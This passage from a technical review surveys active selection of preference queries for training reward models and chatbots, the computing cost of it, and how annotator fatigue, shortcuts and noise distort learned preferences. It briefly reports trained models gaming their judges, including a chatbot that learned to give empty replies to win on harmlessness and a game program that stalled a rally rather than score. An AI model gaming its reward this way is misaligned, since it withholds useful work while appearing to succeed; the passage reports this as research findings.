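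Bıyık and colleagues subtract the cost instead of dividing by it. If a second of the annotator's time is worth 0.01 bits, the three pairs score −0.10, 0.10 and −0.05, so the pair of short replies again scores highest. Subtraction requires someone to decide how much information a second is worth, but it also lets the algorithm stop once every available query has a negative score, because another answer would provide too little information to justify the annotator's time. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this also holds for a longer series of queries, because the answers together can't provide more information than the sum of what each would provide on its own.

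Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, timed 83 people recruited online as they chose the most positive word from a list and said whether it was positive or negative. This took about 4 seconds plus 0.63 seconds for each word in the list, or 5.9 seconds for three words and 10.3 for ten. The researchers then used stored human ratings to simulate answers. In these simulations, the model learned more per answer when the choice was from ten words rather than three, but less per second.

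The researchers also timed people ranking whole lists. With lists of four words, the model needed 468 choices or 191 rankings to reach 75% accuracy. At the measured speeds, the choices would take about 51 minutes and the rankings about 55, because each ranking takes longer. Labelling single words as positive or negative would take 95 minutes. Of all the formats, ranking ten words gave the most information per second. The researchers estimate that choosing queries by information per second cut the total time by more than 57% compared with labelling single words.

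Such results depend on the interface. When Martín-Urcelay and colleagues used a different set of response times, the best query became a choice between two words. They also estimate time only from the format and the number of words, so their method doesn't penalise lists of words that are hard to tell apart.

### Waiting for the next question

Annotators also spend time waiting while the algorithm updates its model and searches for the next query. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) reports that participants in an earlier robot study raised concerns about how slow this was. Choosing several queries at once means fewer waits, but the algorithm can't use the answers to earlier queries in a batch to choose the later ones.

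Suppose the algorithm takes 20 seconds to search for a query and the annotator takes 10 seconds to answer it. If the algorithm chooses queries one at a time and needs 30, the session lasts 15 minutes. If it chooses them in batches of ten and needs 40, the session lasts 8 minutes, provided a search for ten queries takes no longer than a search for one.

*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) keeps near-duplicates out of a batch by starting with the 200 most informative of 500,000 candidate pairwise queries. It then repeatedly finds the two most similar queries and removes the less informative one, until ten are left. The most informative query always survives, so under the paper's assumptions a batch of ten needs at most ten times as many answers to reach the same guarantee as choosing queries one at a time. This bound is very pessimistic because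 it assumes that the other nine queries provide no information.

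## Whether active selection saves labels when training AI models

Before researchers trained chatbots on people's preferences, they tried the method on simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained programs to control the robots and play the games without showing them the score. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which showed better behaviour, that the two were equally good, or that they couldn't compare them. A reward model learned from these answers, called labels, and the program learned to do what the reward model scored highly. The researchers themselves taught a simulated robot to do backflips by making 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

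Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested whether the algorithm learned better from comparisons or scores, using a program that had access to the true score and gave both without error. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than exact scores, probably because the scores varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. In the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

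People needed a moment to understand even the shortest clips, but beyond a certain length, their answering time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers chose the shortest length at which this was true, and the contractors then took 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average.

The researchers chose pairs using query by committee, keeping the tenth of the candidate pairs on which three reward models' predictions varied most. They compared this method with random selection, using the error-free program in place of the contractors, and it gave worse results in some tasks. They call their measure of uncertainty crude and suggest estimating the value of each answer instead.

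The timing of the queries mattered too. When the researchers made all their queries at the start of training, the reward model learned nothing about behaviour that appeared later. In the game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept the same rally going endlessly. Random queries about the program's current behaviour avoid this problem without active selection.

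### What changes with chatbots

A chatbot can write many replies to the same prompt, so an algorithm can choose which prompts to ask about, which replies to compare, or both. Ten replies to each of 500 prompts make 22,500 pairs if annotators compare only replies to the same prompt, and more than 12 million if they can also compare replies to different prompts.

Developers can use the labels in two ways. They can train a reward model and then have the chatbot practise writing replies that score highly, as Christiano and colleagues did with robots. Or they can use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023. DPO trains the chatbot on the labels directly, with no separate reward model. It treats the change in a reply's probability as the reply's utility:

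$$u = \beta \ln\frac{q}{q_0}$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the chatbot would now write this exact reply, $q_0$ was that probability before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. Training puts these utilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the chatbot to make the recorded choices more probable.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2, and training has made reply A 148 times as likely as before while leaving reply B unchanged. The difference in utility is $0.2 \times \ln 148 = 1$, so the model predicts that 73% of choices will go to A. An increase of about 5% in the probability of each word is enough to make a 100-word reply 148 times as likely.

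The choice between the two methods affects how much time and computation active selection takes. A small reward model that works on ready-made features can be trained on a new batch of labels in minutes. With DPO, the chatbot itself has to be trained on each batch and then generate new replies before the algorithm can choose the next batch.

### Savings with small models

In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, one of the first tests with DPO, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to continue film reviews positively and another to summarise Reddit posts. Both models were very small by current standards, with about 800 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-4 supplied all the labels. In each round, the algorithm chose 128 pairs from a pool of 2,048 or 4,000 prompts.

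Their main rule picks the pairs with the largest predicted difference in utility, rather than near ties. A variant first picks the prompts on which the model is least certain what to write, then applies the same rule. The table shows win rates, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's text. The trained model's reviews were compared with the original model's, and its summaries with human-written ones.

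| Task | Labels | Random selection | Widest difference | Uncertain prompts, then widest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

On reviews, the combined rule did as well with 512 labels as random selection did with 768, a saving of about a third. On summaries, the main rule did as well with 256 labels as random selection did with 512. But random selection improved by only one point between 256 and 512 labels, about the size of the standard error, so this saving is very uncertain. At 128 labels there was no clear difference on either task, because the model had no preferences to base its choices on until then.

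Muldrew and colleagues chose this rule because DPO learns most from predictions that turn out to be wrong. The size of each update depends partly on the probability the model gave the losing reply. If the model gives A a 90% chance of being preferred, that probability is 0.1 when the annotator picks A and 0.9 when the annotator picks B. For a near tie, it is about 0.5 either way. On average, then, it is larger for the 90% pairs than for near ties only if the model gets more than half of the 90% pairs wrong.

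The rule found many confident mistakes, but a model that is learning should make fewer of them over time. Choosing pairs with a wide predicted difference may also help simply because the replies tend to be really different, so the label is less likely to be random.

### Savings when training a reward model

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, tested eight selection methods on reward models. The reward models used features from language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and larger existing reward models simulated the annotators. D-optimal design outperformed the other methods, including the rule that picks the widest predicted difference, on both data sets, one about helpful replies and the other about harmless ones. Its results also varied less between runs than the other methods' results. Shen and colleagues plot the gains as curves but do not calculate how many labels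 were saved.

D-optimal design worked better with smaller batches, since each choice could use more recent answers. Retraining on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes, so small batches were practical. All the methods also learned faster when the algorithm could compare replies to different prompts, perhaps because this put their utilities on one scale. A person may find it odd and difficult to compare a recipe with tax advice, though a reward model can do so instantly.

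A different rule did best in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026). Like Bergström and colleagues' GURO, it favours pairs where it is still unclear which reply is better over pairs where only the size of the difference is uncertain.

Zhao and Jun proved that a rule that stops asking about easy pairs can save many labels when a few pairs are much harder than the rest. In their example, each query gives information about one unknown number. Suppose there are 15 such numbers, and the difference in utility is 1 for 14 pairs and 0.1 for the last. A rule that reduces all the uncertainty evenly needs a number of answers roughly proportional to 15/0.1², or 1,500. For the new rule, the corresponding figure is about 15 + 1/0.1², or 115.

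They then tested the new rule on stored human labels that the AI company Anthropic had collected. They trained a reward model on features from a language model with 2 billion parameters, in batches of 50 labels, and repeated the experiment 50 times. With the new rule, the reward model predicted held-out human choices more accurately than with random selection or four other methods. D-optimal design did well early and then levelled off, while uncertainty sampling began slowly and nearly caught up.

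The researchers also had each reward model pick the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models then scored the chosen replies. The new rule scored higher than every alternative on both, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) reports a saving of about 86%, much larger than Muldrew and colleagues found, in a simulation that ranked 100 items with known utilities. The best method borrows from Swiss chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar scores, and favours pairs in which each item has a close to 50% chance of winning. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while the Bradley–Terry model with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better.

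This figure is weak evidence about chatbots. A set of 100 items has only 4,950 pairs, so 17,500 comparisons would cover each pair three or four times. A chatbot developer wants to predict preferences between replies nobody has seen yet, and the simulated items had no features from which to make such predictions. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos present their method as a way to collect better labels for a reward model, not as a replacement for one.

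### Choosing prompts by preference variance

Some prompts produce almost no useful pairs. If someone asks a chatbot whether it is an AI assistant, all its replies will say much the same thing. If someone asks how to hack a computer, the replies may range from a refusal to full instructions. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, measure this difference. They generate several replies to a prompt, use an existing reward model to predict the outcome of every pair, and calculate

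$$\text{preference variance} = \text{average of } (p - 0.5)^2$$

where $p$ is the predicted chance that one reply beats the other. The value lies between 0 and 0.25. Three replies with utilities of 2, 0 and −2 give 0.17, and three with utilities of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 give 0.001.

The researchers proved that the size of a DPO update for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. Training on prompts with almost no variance therefore can't change the chatbot much. The result gives only an upper limit, so a prompt with high variance won't necessarily produce a large update.

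Guo and colleagues trained chatbots of 7 and 8 billion parameters on either the half of the prompts with the highest variance or a random half. The reward model also decided which replies won. On a standard test of chatbot replies that corrects for length, the high-variance half raised the win rate by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points over the random half. Before the correction for length, choosing prompts by variance also gave a win rate 1 to 2 points higher than choosing those with the largest gap in estimated utility between any two replies.

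On the UltraFeedback data set, a chatbot trained on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance had a win rate of 37.0%, compared with 36.4% for one trained on the whole set. This comparison did not include a chatbot trained on a random 10%, which might also have come close. Guo and colleagues call the labels human, but UltraFeedback is usually described as a set of AI labels, so the result is weak evidence about human annotators.

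Selecting prompts by preference variance also requires a good reward model before anyone labels the new prompts, and training that model takes many labels. The method therefore saves labels only for developers who already have such a model.

### When random selection did as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection with DPO on newer models. They used four chatbots with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and three goals: giving harmless replies, giving helpful replies and following instructions. Each chatbot first learned to imitate the preferred replies in its data set. Six AI judges provided all the labels. Three were reward models, including the weak DeBERTa and the safety-focused Beaver, and three were versions of GPT-5.

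Oh and colleagues compared random selection with Muldrew and colleagues' combined rule, an active method that picks uncertain prompts and then the pairs with the widest predicted difference. They ran each combination of goal, judge and chatbot three times with each method. Random selection had the higher average win rate against the original chatbot in 17 of the 27 combinations. With the largest chatbot and GPT-5 judges, random selection reached win rates of 53% to 58%, while active selection reached 49% to 52%, about even with the original chatbot.

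The researchers also measured each chatbot's accuracy on seven standard tests, because a chatbot can please a judge without improving. In one run with Beaver as the judge, the smaller chatbot, Gemma-2B, learned to give no reply. Its average reply shrank from 206 characters to zero, while its win rate for harmlessness rose above 70%.

Active selection seemed to protect Gemma-2B from this kind of collapse. When the goal was harmlessness, random selection lowered its average test accuracy by 9.6 points with Beaver as the judge and 12.4 points with DeBERTa, while active selection hardly changed it. The results varied widely between runs, which suggests that some runs collapsed and others did not.

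The protection was not reliable. Another chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B, showed the same benefit with DeBERTa when the goal was harmlessness but the reverse when the goal was following instructions. In that case, active selection lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on average, while random selection raised it by 1.1. Each method had only three runs, and a single collapse can produce an average loss of this size, so luck may explain much of the pattern.

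Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection. One cycle of choosing pairs, collecting labels and updating the chatbot took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. Most of the extra time was spent generating candidate replies and calculating the chatbot's uncertainty about them.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | What the researchers trained | Source of labels | Result compared with random selection |
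|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Reward models for robots and games | Error-free program | Worse in some tasks |
| Muldrew and colleagues | Language models, with DPO | GPT-4 | Roughly a third to a half fewer labels |
| Shen and colleagues | Reward models | Larger reward models | Better with D-optimal design |
| Zhao and Jun | Reward model | People (stored answers) | More accurate |
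| Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos | Scores for 100 items | Simulation | About 86% fewer comparisons |
| Guo and colleagues | Chatbots, with DPO | Reward model | Win rate 0.2 to 3.4 points higher |
| Oh and colleagues | Chatbots, with DPO | Reward models and GPT-5 | No consistent gain |

The results probably differ partly because some models had more left to learn. Muldrew and colleagues began with small, older models, and on film reviews random selection was still 12 points below its best result after 256 labels. Oh and colleagues' chatbots had already learned a great deal and had just been trained on good replies. If almost any pair is enough to improve such a chatbot, a selection rule can add little.

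Oh and colleagues also used far more labels, about 10,000 examples for each goal, while Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 768 or fewer. On film reviews, the main rule's advantage over random selection shrank from 6 points at 256 labels to 2 points at 768, so random selection might have caught up with a few thousand. But on summaries, the advantage was still growing when the experiment ended.

Random selection also does better when the pool contains few useless pairs. A selection rule would have much more room to improve on it in a pool full of prompts like "Are you an AI assistant?" Oh and colleagues suggest that replies from the current chatbot already make a good pool, for much the same reason that Christiano and colleagues' programs benefited from queries about their current behaviour. This can't be the whole explanation, because Muldrew and colleagues also used fresh replies from the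 current model.

Oh and colleagues tested a single selection rule, and their result doesn't extend to other rules. D-optimal design beat a similar rule in Shen and colleagues' tests, and choosing prompts by preference variance beat choosing them by the largest gap. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) provides some evidence in favour of wide differences. Its system favours pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, and it matched or beat earlier methods with one-sixth as much data. Those methods built their pairs by fixed recipes, so this is not a direct comparison with random selection.

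Two papers that report results for "preference certainty" may have tested opposite methods. Muldrew and colleagues' original rule chooses the pairs with the highest certainty. *CoAct* (2026) includes this rule as a baseline but describes it as choosing the pairs with the lowest certainty, which would be near ties.

The best rule probably also depends on what the labels are for. Zhao and Jun judged a reward model by whether it ordered replies correctly, and close pairs matter for that. A chatbot trained with DPO has to learn what to write, so an obviously better reply may be a more useful example than a slightly better one. A more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better chatbot, and Zhao and Jun leave open how the two are connected.

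Large savings may also come from changing the whole training process. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used fewer than 20,000 labels to match a chatbot trained on 200,000. Their system chooses informative queries using a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. It also updates both the reward model and the chatbot as labels arrive, and adds a small bonus to every training signal. The comparison chatbot learned from labels collected in advance. The tenfold saving therefore comes from all these differences together, and active selection may account for only a small part of it.

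### When the computing pays for itself

Oh and colleagues argue that a twentyfold increase in time is hard to justify. This depends on the price of a label. Let $c$ be that price, $g$ the extra computing cost per label, and $s$ the share of labels that active selection saves. Active selection is cheaper when $(1-s)(c+g) < c$, which means

$$s > \frac{g}{c+g}$$

In Oh and colleagues' experiment, each cycle took an extra 172 seconds on one powerful chip. If a cycle collects 64 labels, the batch size they used for training, that adds 2.7 seconds per label. At an assumed $4 an hour for the chip, the extra cost is about 0.3 cents per label.

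| Source of the label | Price of a label | Saving needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist, 10 minutes at $90 an hour | $15 | 0.02% |
| Annotator, 1 minute at $20 an hour | $0.33 | 0.9% |
| Annotator, 3.6 seconds at $7.25 an hour | $0.007 | 29% |
| AI judge, at an assumed price | $0.002 | 60% |

If people provide the labels and take a minute over each, saving even 1% of the labels covers the cost of the extra computing. That cost is therefore a weak argument against active selection with human annotators. A much stronger argument is that Oh and colleagues found no consistent improvement, because if active selection saves no labels, it can't recover its computing cost, however expensive the labels are.

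These figures are for small chatbots. If the computing cost 100 times as much, as it might for a much larger chatbot, active selection would have to reduce the number of one-minute labels by 47% to break even. Paying annotators while they wait can also cost more than the computing. If they are paid during the extra 172 seconds, the break-even saving for one-minute labels rises from 0.9% to about 5%. Giving them other prompts to label in the meantime would avoid this.

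The row for 3.6-second answers uses Christiano and colleagues' figures for an Atari game. They estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and that the computing cost about $25. Eliminating the labels would have cut the total by only 59%, and the researchers concluded that further reductions in labels already had diminishing returns.

### How little of the evidence comes from people

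Among the studies in the table, only Zhao and Jun compared active and random selection using human answers, which had already been collected. In Christiano and colleagues' study, contractors answered queries during training, but the comparison with random selection used answers from the error-free program. None of the studies had people answer both actively and randomly selected queries during training.

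Researchers can use an AI judge in place of people to count how many labels a method needs, but not to measure how much effort those labels would take a person. The judge answers a near tie as quickly as an obvious pair and doesn't get tired. If active selection needs 30% fewer labels, but the chosen pairs are so close that annotators take 50% longer on each, the total time is 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times that of random selection, or 5% more.

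## How tired or careless answers change the learned model

People who compare chatbot replies all afternoon get tired, and some start to answer carelessly. The harm to the preference model depends on how they choose answers when they stop thinking about the replies.

Random answers are the simplest case. Suppose attentive annotators choose reply A over reply B 90% of the time, but one answer in five is a coin flip. A then wins 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 90% preference corresponds to a utility difference of 2.20, and an 82% preference to 1.52. The fitted difference is therefore about 31% too small.

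Random answers shrink wide gaps between replies' learned scores more than narrow ones. If annotators answer 20% of comparisons by coin flip, the gap behind a 60% preference shrinks by 20% and the gap behind a 99% preference by 54%. The coin flips can't reverse a preference, because they pull it toward 50% without crossing it. If they affect all pairs equally, the replies stay in the right order, given enough answers. Near ties require about 56% more answers than they would with attentive annotators.

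The model's ranking of the replies can change if people tire partway through and everyone sees the pairs in the same sequence. Suppose annotators compare A with C in the first hour, while they are attentive, and choose A 90% of the time. Reply B is slightly better than A, and attentive annotators would choose it over C 92% of the time. But they compare B with C in the second hour, when one answer in five is a coin flip, so B wins only 84% of the time. B's fitted lead over C, in log-odds, is then 1.63, against 2.20 for A, so the model ranks B below A. Shuffling the pairs separately for each annotator largely prevents this.

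### Shortcuts, position bias and dropout

Shortcuts can reverse the learned preference order even if the pairs are shuffled. Suppose annotators choose the shorter of two replies 60% of the time when they are attentive, but pick the longer one automatically in one answer in five. The shorter reply then wins 0.8 × 60% = 48% of the comparisons, so it appears worse. If the careless answers had been coin flips instead, it would still have won 58%. This shortcut reverses every pair in which the attentive preference for the shorter reply is between 50% and 62.5%, and collecting more answers makes the wrong order look more certain. A reward model trained on these answers will also favour length in replies that nobody has compared. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists this bias among the common errors in preference data and suggests evaluations that control for length.

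Position bias means favouring the option in a particular place, such as the left of the screen. If each option appears on the left half the time, careless clicks on the left are as random as coin flips and favour neither option. But if a design tool always shows the current favourite on the left, a new option that people prefer 60% of the time could win only 48% of its comparisons.

When annotators quit, the model has fewer answers to learn from, and whose tastes it learns can change. Suppose 50 annotators prefer short replies and 50 prefer detailed ones. If half of the first group quit because they tire of reading long replies, two-thirds of the remaining annotators prefer detailed ones. Even if those annotators all answer carefully, the model no longer represents the original group.

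### Why active selection is more exposed

With active selection, one mistake can waste several later queries. For example, Ge and colleagues' halving method needs seven correct answers in a row to find the weight on accuracy. If one answer in five is a coin flip, one in ten is wrong, and the chance that all seven are right is only 48%. After an early mistake, the algorithm searches a range that doesn't contain the true weight. Probabilistic methods can recover, but they need extra queries. With random selection, a wrong answer doesn't affect which pair comes next.

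Many active methods seek out pairs where the preference is close, and these are the pairs a shortcut can reverse. If annotators pick the longer reply without comparing the two in one answer out of five, a 90% preference for the shorter reply falls to 72%, which still gives the right order, but a 60% preference falls to 48%, which reverses it.

Active selection also makes fatigue harder to measure. As the model improves, the algorithm may ask about increasingly close pairs, so people will contradict themselves more often late in the session even if they are not tired. Researchers can check for this by including randomly chosen pairs throughout.

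### Fatigue and learning in repeated choices

Researchers in transport and environmental economics have studied fatigue for decades, because their surveys ask people to make many similar choices, such as between journeys that differ in price and travel time. They often measure error with a scale factor that multiplies every difference in utility. If the factor falls from 1 to 0.69, a difference of 2.20 looks like 1.52. Fatigue should lower the factor, and learning the task should raise it.

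Much of the concern about fatigue comes from a 1994 survey by Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly, in which error rose over up to 16 choices. Daly later returned to the question with two colleagues. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, review studies with very mixed results, including these:

| Choices per person | What happened to error |
|---|---|
| 4 | Lower on the last choice than on the first |
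| 8 | No clear change |
| 12 | Higher in the second half |
| 16 | Learning outweighed fatigue for the first 10 choices |
| 16 | Highest in the middle, lowest on the last choice |
| 5, 9, 13 or 17 | Slightly higher with 17 choices than with 5, but lower with 9 than with 5 |
| 96 | Fell at first, then rose |

Hess and colleagues then analysed several surveys of their own, with up to 16 choices each. They had shuffled the questions for each person, so hard questions could not cluster at the end and be mistaken for fatigue. Error did not generally rise during the surveys, and allowing for changes in error made little difference to the results. But 16 choices may take only a quarter of an hour, far less than an annotator's working day. Sawtooth Software's *Respondent Fatigue in Choice-Based Conjoint* (2024) describes three studies with 32 choices each, which found fatigue but only limited effects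 on the results.

An average can also hide differences between people, because one person's learning can cancel out another's fatigue. Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015), in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, analysed a survey about protecting rare fish in Ireland. About two-thirds of respondents had steady preferences and a steady amount of error. Most of the others changed early on, as they learned, and again toward the end, as they tired.

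A shortcut can make answers more consistent, so falling error is not always a good sign. Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and Wall (2022), in *The More You Ask, the Less You Get*, describe an experiment with 144 choices between $20 now and a larger sum later. Since the $20 never changes, people can learn to ignore it and look only at how many dollars they would gain per day of waiting. That rule gives quick, reliable answers, but it fits few decisions outside the experiment.

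Li and colleagues tracked participants' mouse and eye movements and found that participants relied more on such habits as the questions went on. The preferences estimated from the answers predicted behaviour in other settings best after as few as seven questions. The researchers would have missed this problem if they had measured only error.

### Longer sessions with videos and text

In *Randomised Pair Comparison* (Eichhorn, Ni and Eg, 2010), 34 people each spent an hour judging 150 pairs of eight-second video clips. When the researchers divided the hour into five 12-minute blocks, they found no significant change in accuracy on pairs with a clear difference in quality.

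For pairs of identical clips, participants gave more neutral answers in the last block than in the first. They may have been tired and stopped looking for differences, but neutral was also the correct answer, so they may have become better at the task. Participants could take breaks whenever they wanted, so the study doesn't show how they would have done without them.

Agreement between annotators fell sharply in a longer project. For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They finished the seventh batch about ten weeks after starting the project.

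Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute part of this decline to "autopilot" labelling, because two of the three students gave increasingly long runs of the same label. The average run across all three grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. This is weak evidence of fatigue, because tweets in random order would produce runs of about 1.6, given how common each label was in the final data, and a student who called more tweets neutral would also have longer runs.

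Later batches also overlapped with tests and deadlines, and the students labelled the same tweets days or weeks apart. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Their standards may have drifted, or the 0.98 may come from sessions in which they sat together. The students became faster mainly between the first two batches, well before agreement dropped, so speed doesn't explain the decline.

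*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports how quickly annotation quality falls with different formats. Du randomly divided 15 professional annotators into three groups of five. One group chose the better of two chatbot replies, and another used a five-point scale. The third used sliders to show how much they supported and opposed each reply, and the software counted the remainder as hesitation.

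| Format | Seconds per example | Difficulty, 1 to 10 | Loss of quality per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple choice | 45.2 | 6.8 | 0.08 |
| Five-point scale | 52.8 | 7.2 | 0.06 |
| Sliders | 38.1 | 5.4 | 0.03 |

These figures don't establish that sliders are less tiring than choices. With five people per group, one or two who tired easily could account for much of the difference, and Du gives no margins of error. It is also unclear what "quality" measures. The sliders had their own formula for agreement, so if quality depends on agreement, the three rates may not be comparable. All three groups judged replies side by side, so the study doesn't test whether comparing replies is less tiring than rating them one at a time. The study does give a reason to run a larger experiment in which each person tries every format in a random order.

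### Tests that add mistakes on purpose

Researchers can study the effect of wrong answers more precisely by adding them to correct ones. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robots with simulated annotators who each had one fault. One annotator gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, as if it had flipped a coin one time in five. Another followed the Bradley–Terry model and so made most of its mistakes on close pairs, in which the two clips were of similar quality. Others skipped pairs in which neither clip showed the desired behaviour, called close pairs equal, or judged clips mainly by how they ended.

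The robots often performed poorly when simulated annotators gave wrong answers, but they learned well from annotators who skipped pairs or called them equal. On one hard task, walking on four legs, these annotators were even more useful than one who always picked the better clip. Active selection also did better than random selection on this task, although it led to more "equal" answers. These results are encouraging, but the simulated annotators never got tired, so their faults stayed the same from the first query to the last.

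In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran a similar test on language models with 770 million parameters. A larger reward model supplied the correct answers, and the researchers made 5% to 50% of them wrong before training with DPO. They then measured how often the trained model's text beat the original model's.

Gao and colleagues found that when fewer than 30% of the answers were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of the answers wrong, the trained models beat the original more than half the time, as one would expect if random errors weaken preferences without reversing them. The results were similar whether the errors were completely random or fell mostly on close pairs.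 The researchers did not test shortcuts such as choosing the longer reply.

Removing doubtful pairs helped when the mistakes fell mostly on close pairs. The researchers got consistent improvements by keeping only pairs for which the reward model was at least 80% confident, even though this removed more than half the data. Filtering did not help against completely random mistakes, which were just as common among the remaining pairs. A real developer would probably benefit less, because the researchers filtered with the same reward model that had defined the correct answers.

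If developers know the error rate, they can correct for it. When 10% of answers are reversed, an observed preference of 82% implies a true preference of (82 − 10)/80 = 90%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of this correction for DPO:

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L_{\text{recorded}} - \epsilon\,L_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2\epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the share of reversed answers, $L_{\text{recorded}}$ is the usual training penalty for the recorded choice, and $L_{\text{reversed}}$ is the penalty for the opposite choice. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the denominator is zero, because the answers contain no information to recover.

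The correction works only if the errors are random and $\epsilon$ is right. If annotators were attentive and really did prefer A 82% of the time, the correction would exaggerate their preference to 90%. It doesn't fix shortcuts either. In the earlier example, it would change the shorter reply's 48% to 47.5%, which is still below 50% when it should be above.

### Disagreement that rest does not remove

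Estimates of the error rate vary widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for a large set of human choices between chatbot replies. Some of these apparent errors may be differences of taste. If one annotator chooses short replies 90% of the time and another chooses detailed ones 90% of the time, their pooled answers split evenly. The fitted gap is zero, as it would be if both had answered at random, but letting the annotators rest would not change it.

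In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 professional annotators judge pairs of replies from the same collection, with three people judging each pair. Individual answers differed from the consensus on 20% of pairs for harmlessness and 23% for helpfulness. Some differences between people were lasting. Among the ten who did both tasks, those who often answered "neutral" in one also tended to do so in the other (correlation 0.73). An AI model also predicted a person's answers about 3 to 4 percentage points better from that person's own earlier answers than from other people's.

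He et al. did not measure fatigue. To distinguish it from unusual taste, a researcher could repeat some early queries late in the session and again after a rest. Someone with unusual but stable taste should mostly give the same answers all three times. If someone is tired late in the session, their answers then should differ from those they gave early on and after the rest.

### Checks, breaks and models of reliability

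Repeating a query can reveal random answers but not a consistent shortcut, since someone who always picks the longer reply will do so again. Eichhorn and colleagues hid more targeted checks in their sessions by showing every pair in both orders, which reveals position bias, and by including pairs of identical clips. A check for the length shortcut could pair a short, correct reply with a long, wrong one.

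Identifying an unreliable annotator takes many checks. Someone who answers at random one time in five will get only one in ten obvious queries wrong on average, and has a 12% chance of passing 20 checks without a mistake. Checks also take time. The identical clips made up a fifth of Eichhorn and colleagues' hour-long session.

Shorter sessions are another option. Eichhorn and colleagues also gave 49 people a random 30 pairs each, which took 12 minutes. These sessions produced less than a third as many answers in total as the hour-long ones, but the average answers from the two had a correlation of 0.97. Most of the participants did both versions, which probably raised the correlation. Short sessions can therefore be enough, but the result doesn't show that they made people more accurate.

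There is less evidence about breaks. He et al. let annotators pause after every ten pairs but had no comparison group without breaks. Long gaps may reduce agreement if annotators' standards drift. Abdulmumin et al. recommend that everyone label the same batch within a set period, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests calibration tasks and regular audits to catch drift.

A skip or "about equal" button gives tired people an alternative to guessing, and Lee and colleagues' simulations suggest that using it does much less harm than giving a wrong answer. But people differ in how they use the button. Given He and colleagues' finding about neutral answers, if a model is built to count every neutral answer as a near tie, personal habits will affect its estimates of the replies.

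Researchers can also estimate how reliable each annotator is. One way is to add a reliability $a_k$ for annotator $k$ to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P_k(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_k(u_A-u_B)}}$$

With $a_k = 1$, a gap of 2.20 gives a 90% preference. With $a_k = 0.5$, the same gap gives 75%, and each answer on a near tie carries a quarter as much information. The model therefore gives careful annotators more influence. To account for fatigue, $a_k$ also has to vary during the session, because one average would give too little weight to a person's early answers and too much to their late ones.

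Such a model can treat an unusual taste as carelessness. If nine annotators prefer detailed replies and the tenth consistently prefers short ones, the model will estimate the tenth's reliability as very low. Estimating reliability from questions with obvious answers avoids this. The practical benefits are also uncertain. In Mohammadi and Ascenso's image and video tests, the active method that gave less weight to unreliable annotators did not beat random selection. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) chooses annotators by their mood and fatigue, but its tests simulate fatigue by assuming a 2% or 4% drop in performance.

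## Getting more from each item a person reads

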